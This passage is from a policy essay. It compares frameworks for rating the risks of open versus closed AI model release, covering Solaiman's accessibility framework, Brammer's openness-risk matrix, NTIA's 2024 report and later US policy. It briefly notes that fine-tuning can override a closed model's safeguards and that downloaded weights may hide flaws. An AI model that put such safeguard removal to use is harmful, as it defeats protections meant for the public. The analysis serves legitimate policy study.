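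*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) bases a new framework on the distinction between availability and accessibility. A component is available if the developer has released it, and accessible if people can actually use it. Accessibility depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, fine-tuning tools and the skill they require. Utility is what the model offers a given user, such as the languages it handles and how much text it can take in.

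Each of these can help or hinder both well-meaning and malicious users. High running costs shut out poorly funded researchers along with some criminals. A model that works well in a little-used language helps the people who speak it, but it also helps attackers in places where companies may have few people to monitor abuse.

Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight and two closed models, all near the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. The prices below are per million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

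| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Private | Private |
| Chips needed to run it | 8 to 12 Nvidia H100s | 8 Nvidia H200s | Developer supplies them | Developer supplies them |
| API price, input | $5 | $0.07 to $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price, output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Fine-tuning possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
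| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

Running Llama on one's own machines required at least $200,000 worth of chips, or $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision and full input length. DeepSeek v3 required $256,000 worth. Servers and electricity cost extra. Most people could use these open-weight models only through someone else's service, where Llama cost more than the closed model Claude. DeepSeek was much cheaper than any of the others.

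Apart from DeepSeek's price, the four models raised largely similar considerations, and the authors conclude that knowing whether a model's weights are public is not enough to determine who can use it. The choice of models favors that conclusion, because all four were leading products with companies ready to host them, while a small academic model may have public weights and no interface. Even when the services are similar, open-weight models still differ in that people can run them where nobody can monitor their use. The framework helps identify who can use a model, but the authors did not measure how much harm or benefit followed.

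In a May 2025 talk, Solaiman illustrated both halves of the distinction. Llama 3.1 405B was open but too expensive for many people to work with. ChatGPT, though closed, was so easy to use that a man who blew up a Cybertruck on January 1 that year had used it to work on his attack. She also said that in 2023 she had not thought through "broader integration," meaning that small open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, can become part of many other products and services around the world. The 2023 levels describe what a developer releases, so they do not capture how far a model then spreads.

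In these terms, Brammer's gradient of access is mostly a gradient of availability. DeepSeek v3 and the small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 are all downloadable, but running v3 requires a quarter of a million dollars' worth of chips, while the smallest R1-derived model can run on a personal computer. Brammer considered practical access inconsistently. She based her high bias rating for query APIs largely on the size of the audience, but did not consider audience size in her low-medium rating for malicious use at the same level, even though a service with millions of users will also reach more people who want to misuse it.

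Brammer also assumes in her API ratings for levels 2 and 3 that users cannot alter the model, so the ratings probably understate the risk of a service that sells fine-tuning. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards, even when the user intends no harm.

There is still a good case for rating availability, because the developer decides it directly, while practical barriers tend to fall, as Brammer expected and as happened with DeepSeek's small models. Her ratings are therefore a better guide to what a determined, well-funded user could eventually do than to how many people will misuse a model soon after release. A forecast of misuse would have to include cost and ease of use. For a common crime such as fraud, it might well predict more misuse of a popular chat page than of a downloadable model that few people can run.

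## Policy uses and the dispute over ranking risk by openness

The clearest record of policymakers using the two scales comes from a US government consultation on open-weight models. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with "widely available" weights and make recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on information policy, handled the work. It published its questions in the Federal Register in February 2024, two months after Brammer's report came out.

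### The request for comment

NTIA cited Brammer and Solaiman together in footnote 2 for the statement that public models from Meta, Mistral and others had created a growing supply of "open" models that people could fine-tune with widely available computing. It cited Brammer alone in footnote 14 for the claim that public weights and the falling cost of fine-tuning give malicious people opportunities to do harm. Footnote 15 cites her report again, along with a newspaper article, for the concern that a lack of monitoring could make fake intimate images and mass disinformation worse.

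NTIA cited Solaiman and the Stanford HAI brief, but not Brammer, for the idea that openness comes in gradients (footnote 20). It used Brammer's report as a source on risk and did not mention her seven levels or her ratings. Two of NTIA's questions are still close to hers. It asked whether web applications, APIs and local copies of an open model carry different risks, and how the risks change when a developer publishes the training data or code along with the weights, which is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6. Anyone studying open models might ask these questions, so the overlap does not show that her report prompted them.

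The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with about 375 member companies, including AI developers, used the gradient to argue against ranking models by openness. SIIA's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) quoted NTIA's sentence about gradients, listed seven levels and concluded that knowing only whether a model's weights are public would give policymakers little guidance. It said openness "is but one factor" in risk. SIIA wanted officials to assess specific models and focus on harmful uses, with direct oversight only for a narrowly defined group of dangerous models.

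SIIA credited the sentence about gradients to Brammer and Solaiman, although NTIA had cited Stanford HAI there instead of Brammer, and the seven levels SIIA listed are Stanford's. SIIA's members also stand to gain from narrow oversight. Brammer had used a gradient to sort risks, but SIIA used one to argue that sorting by openness alone is not enough. That argument does not depend on the attribution or on the members' interests. If openness has many degrees and affects several risks differently, it is a poor single test for regulation.

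*Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*, Nihill's article in the trade publication CyberScoop, gave a simpler account of Brammer's gradient. It listed the seven levels and reported that the risk of malicious use rises with access, but left out the bias ratings, which do not rise steadily. It also put the low-medium rating at modular API access, one level too high.

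### NTIA's answer

NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report describes openness as a spectrum. It cites Shevlane on giving different people different access at different times, and Solaiman on gradients of release and on how long the research between stages can take. It does not cite Brammer or IST. That does not mean NTIA rejected her ratings, but there is no visible link between them and its recommendations.

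NTIA organized its analysis around marginal risk, an approach that commenters generally supported. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk differs in size between models with public weights and comparable models without them.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or weak to fall under the executive order.
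3. The risk comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

The third condition follows from the difficulty of recalling weights once they are released. A restriction works best on models that nobody has released yet, so the relevant measure is how much risk the next model would add. Brammer's matrix addresses the first condition because it compares levels of access, but it has no baseline for the other two.

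NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, but acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity for much of this. The recommendation was therefore narrower than an endorsement of open release. NTIA accepted part of Brammer's general claim, because it expected open models to generally increase both risks and benefits.

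### The case for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make the critics' argument most fully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which both SIIA and NTIA drew on. They propose six steps for assessing a possible misuse. For phishing, an analyst would first describe the threat (who would send what to whom), then establish how much phishing already happens without open models and how well existing defenses, such as email filters, cope with it. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models add to the problem, assess how easily the defenses could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

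Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven types of misuse and found that for several of them, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk. The table lists their findings beside NTIA's from the same year.

| Misuse | Assessment in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (scam messages aimed at specific people) | Possibly the largest near-term gain for cyberattackers | NTIA |
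| Finding software flaws to attack | Low marginal risk, partly because defenders can use AI too | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Disinformation | Disputed, since spreading it may be harder than writing it | NTIA |
| Biological weapons | No more help than a web search | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Voice cloning | Already possible with closed tools | NTIA |
| Intimate images made without consent | Considerable marginal risk | Kapoor and colleagues |
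| Child sexual abuse images | More risk than from closed models or older technology | NTIA |

Brammer's matrix puts all seven in one row and gives them one rating at each level of access. A rating of "high" for fully open models fits the last two rows of the table well, but it had little support in 2024 for biological weapons. The table is more useful than a single rating to a policymaker who wants to reduce harm, because it suggests where restricting weights might make a difference. SIIA urged Congress to target one harm directly, without restricting weights, by making it a crime to create or share intimate images without consent.

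The assessments for cyberattacks and biological weapons cover the models of early 2024. These assessments are evidence that open release added little risk at the time, but they cannot support the same conclusion about the models of 2026, because models have improved a great deal since then.

### Evidence that comes too late

That limitation also supports the best reply from Brammer's side. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous in open form may arrive after people have downloaded it. NTIA conceded this, writing that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models were released. A government that waits for proof of marginal risk could act too late for a restriction to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the release of weights as irreversible, though this matters little for weak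 models.

NTIA's third condition has a related weakness. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, no single release adds much marginal risk, but ten releases could together increase risk substantially. NTIA partly addressed this by saying that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, although its definition doesn't limit the total risk.

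NTIA's solution to the problem of late evidence was to watch closed models. Open-weight models tend to match the abilities of the best closed ones after a delay, and NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have that long to act before people could download its equivalent. Commenters' estimates of the delay in 2024 ranged from about six months to a year and a half.

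Recent estimates put the delay at the short end of that range or below it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a delay of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. The methods differ, so these figures do not establish a trend. But a few months is very little time for a government to test a model, agree on a response and put it into force.

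A short delay also weakens the case for restricting any one developer. If a company keeps a model behind an API and a rival publishes a similar one three months later, the company has delayed open access to such a model by only three months. The delay may be useful, for instance for repairing software flaws before attackers can find them with an unmonitored model, but it is much less than the permanent control that Brammer's lower risk ratings for APIs seem to imply.

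### Capability and openness

Because Brammer's matrix leaves out capability, it can rate a weak model as riskier than a powerful one. For example, its rating for malicious use is high for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 that Solaiman classed as fully open, but low-medium for a hosted model that can break into websites by itself. NTIA cited early evidence in 2024 that some closed models could do this. Yet an attacker trying to break into websites would get almost no help from GPT-J, even with the freedom to alter it. The hosted model would provide more help even if its safeguards failed only once in a hundred attempts.

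Brammer's reasonable answer is that her ratings are meant for comparing ways to release the same model. If the developer of the hosted model published its weights, attackers would no longer need to get past the safeguards, and nobody could cut them off. OpenAI made this point in its comment to NTIA. It had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from misusing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. The matrix is therefore more useful to a developer choosing how to release one model than to a regulator deciding which of many models to worry about.

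Risk does not depend on capability alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with public weights, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the ten billion that NTIA used as its lower limit. People have used it and its fine-tuned versions to make sexual images of children. NTIA had some of its clearest evidence of marginal risk for this harm, but the models involved were too small to meet the executive order's definition, and a rule that covered only the largest models would not have applied to them.

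Openness seems to matter most once a model is capable enough to help cause a given harm, and models reach that point much earlier for fake photographs than for biological weapons. A useful ranking would need to account for both openness and capability, and to assess each kind of harm separately.

### The closed end

Critics also question whether closed models deserve their low ratings. NTIA noted that the fake intimate images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. A closed model also produced the voice in a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. These cases only weakly challenge Brammer's ratings, because both involved tools that the public could use. Such tools fall at her API levels, where she rated the risk of malicious use as low-medium or medium. The cases do refute the looser claim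 that models are safe as long as their weights are private.

Level 0, where outsiders have no access, is harder to judge. The low rating for malicious use is sensible as long as the weights do not leak, because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach. The low ratings for compliance failure and loss of human oversight assume that the developer obeys the rules and supervises its own model properly. Outsiders cannot check this, so "unknown" might have been a fairer rating for both. SIIA raised a similar concern about closed models in general, whose safety depends on how well the developer has reduced the risks.

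### Whether expert ratings can support rules

A government needs a defensible reason to forbid a company from publishing its work, and an undefined medium-high rating from a working group would probably not be enough. NTIA thought that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights as speech, but NTIA left that question to the courts.

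In an appendix, NTIA sketched an alternative in the form of a grid, using the example of someone building a weapon with AI help. One axis shows how much training the person would still need, from a specialized doctorate down to none, and the other shows how hard it is to get the materials. Each cell lists possible responses. If someone with a specialized master's degree could build the weapon with materials from an unregulated specialty supplier, the government should consider restricting certain models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could build it and the materials are heavily regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing.

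The grid was only a template, and experts would still have to judge how much a model helps, but it is a better basis for rules than Brammer's matrix. Evaluators can test whether a model helps a hobbyist complete a task and update the answer when a new model appears. Under the grid, access to the model is one of the things the government might restrict in response to the results, whereas Brammer's matrix starts with access. Her ratings are still useful earlier, when officials have little evidence and must decide what to study first.

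*Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) proposes a tiered approach in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer should release a model. This would let developers release weak models openly from the start and hold back dangerous ones, which a ranking by openness cannot do. However, the approach depends on tests that find dangerous abilities before release, and Brammer includes a category for capability overhang because tests can miss them. It would also have little effect on developers in countries that did not adopt it.

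### US policy since 2024

NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept or promote them, and it chose monitoring. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to NTIA's report. His administration then moved toward promotion. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encouraged open-source and open-weight models while leaving developers to decide how to release their models.

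By late 2026 the political argument had shifted to where open models come from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later could take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them.

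In 2024 NTIA worried mainly that rival countries would use American weights to advance their own military and commercial AI. It also hoped that good American open models would give other countries less reason to adopt Chinese ones. Neither gradient accounts for a model's country of origin. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both have downloadable weights, and Brammer's matrix would not distinguish between them.

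A model's origin can reverse Brammer's ordering of risk by openness. An American company that uses a Chinese model through the developer's own API sends its data to that developer, who can also change the model or cut off access. If the company instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, it does not have to share its data with the developer, as NTIA pointed out about open weights in general. The downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws or biases. But for a user who distrusts the developer, the developer's control over an API is a source of risk, while Brammer's ratings treat it as protection.
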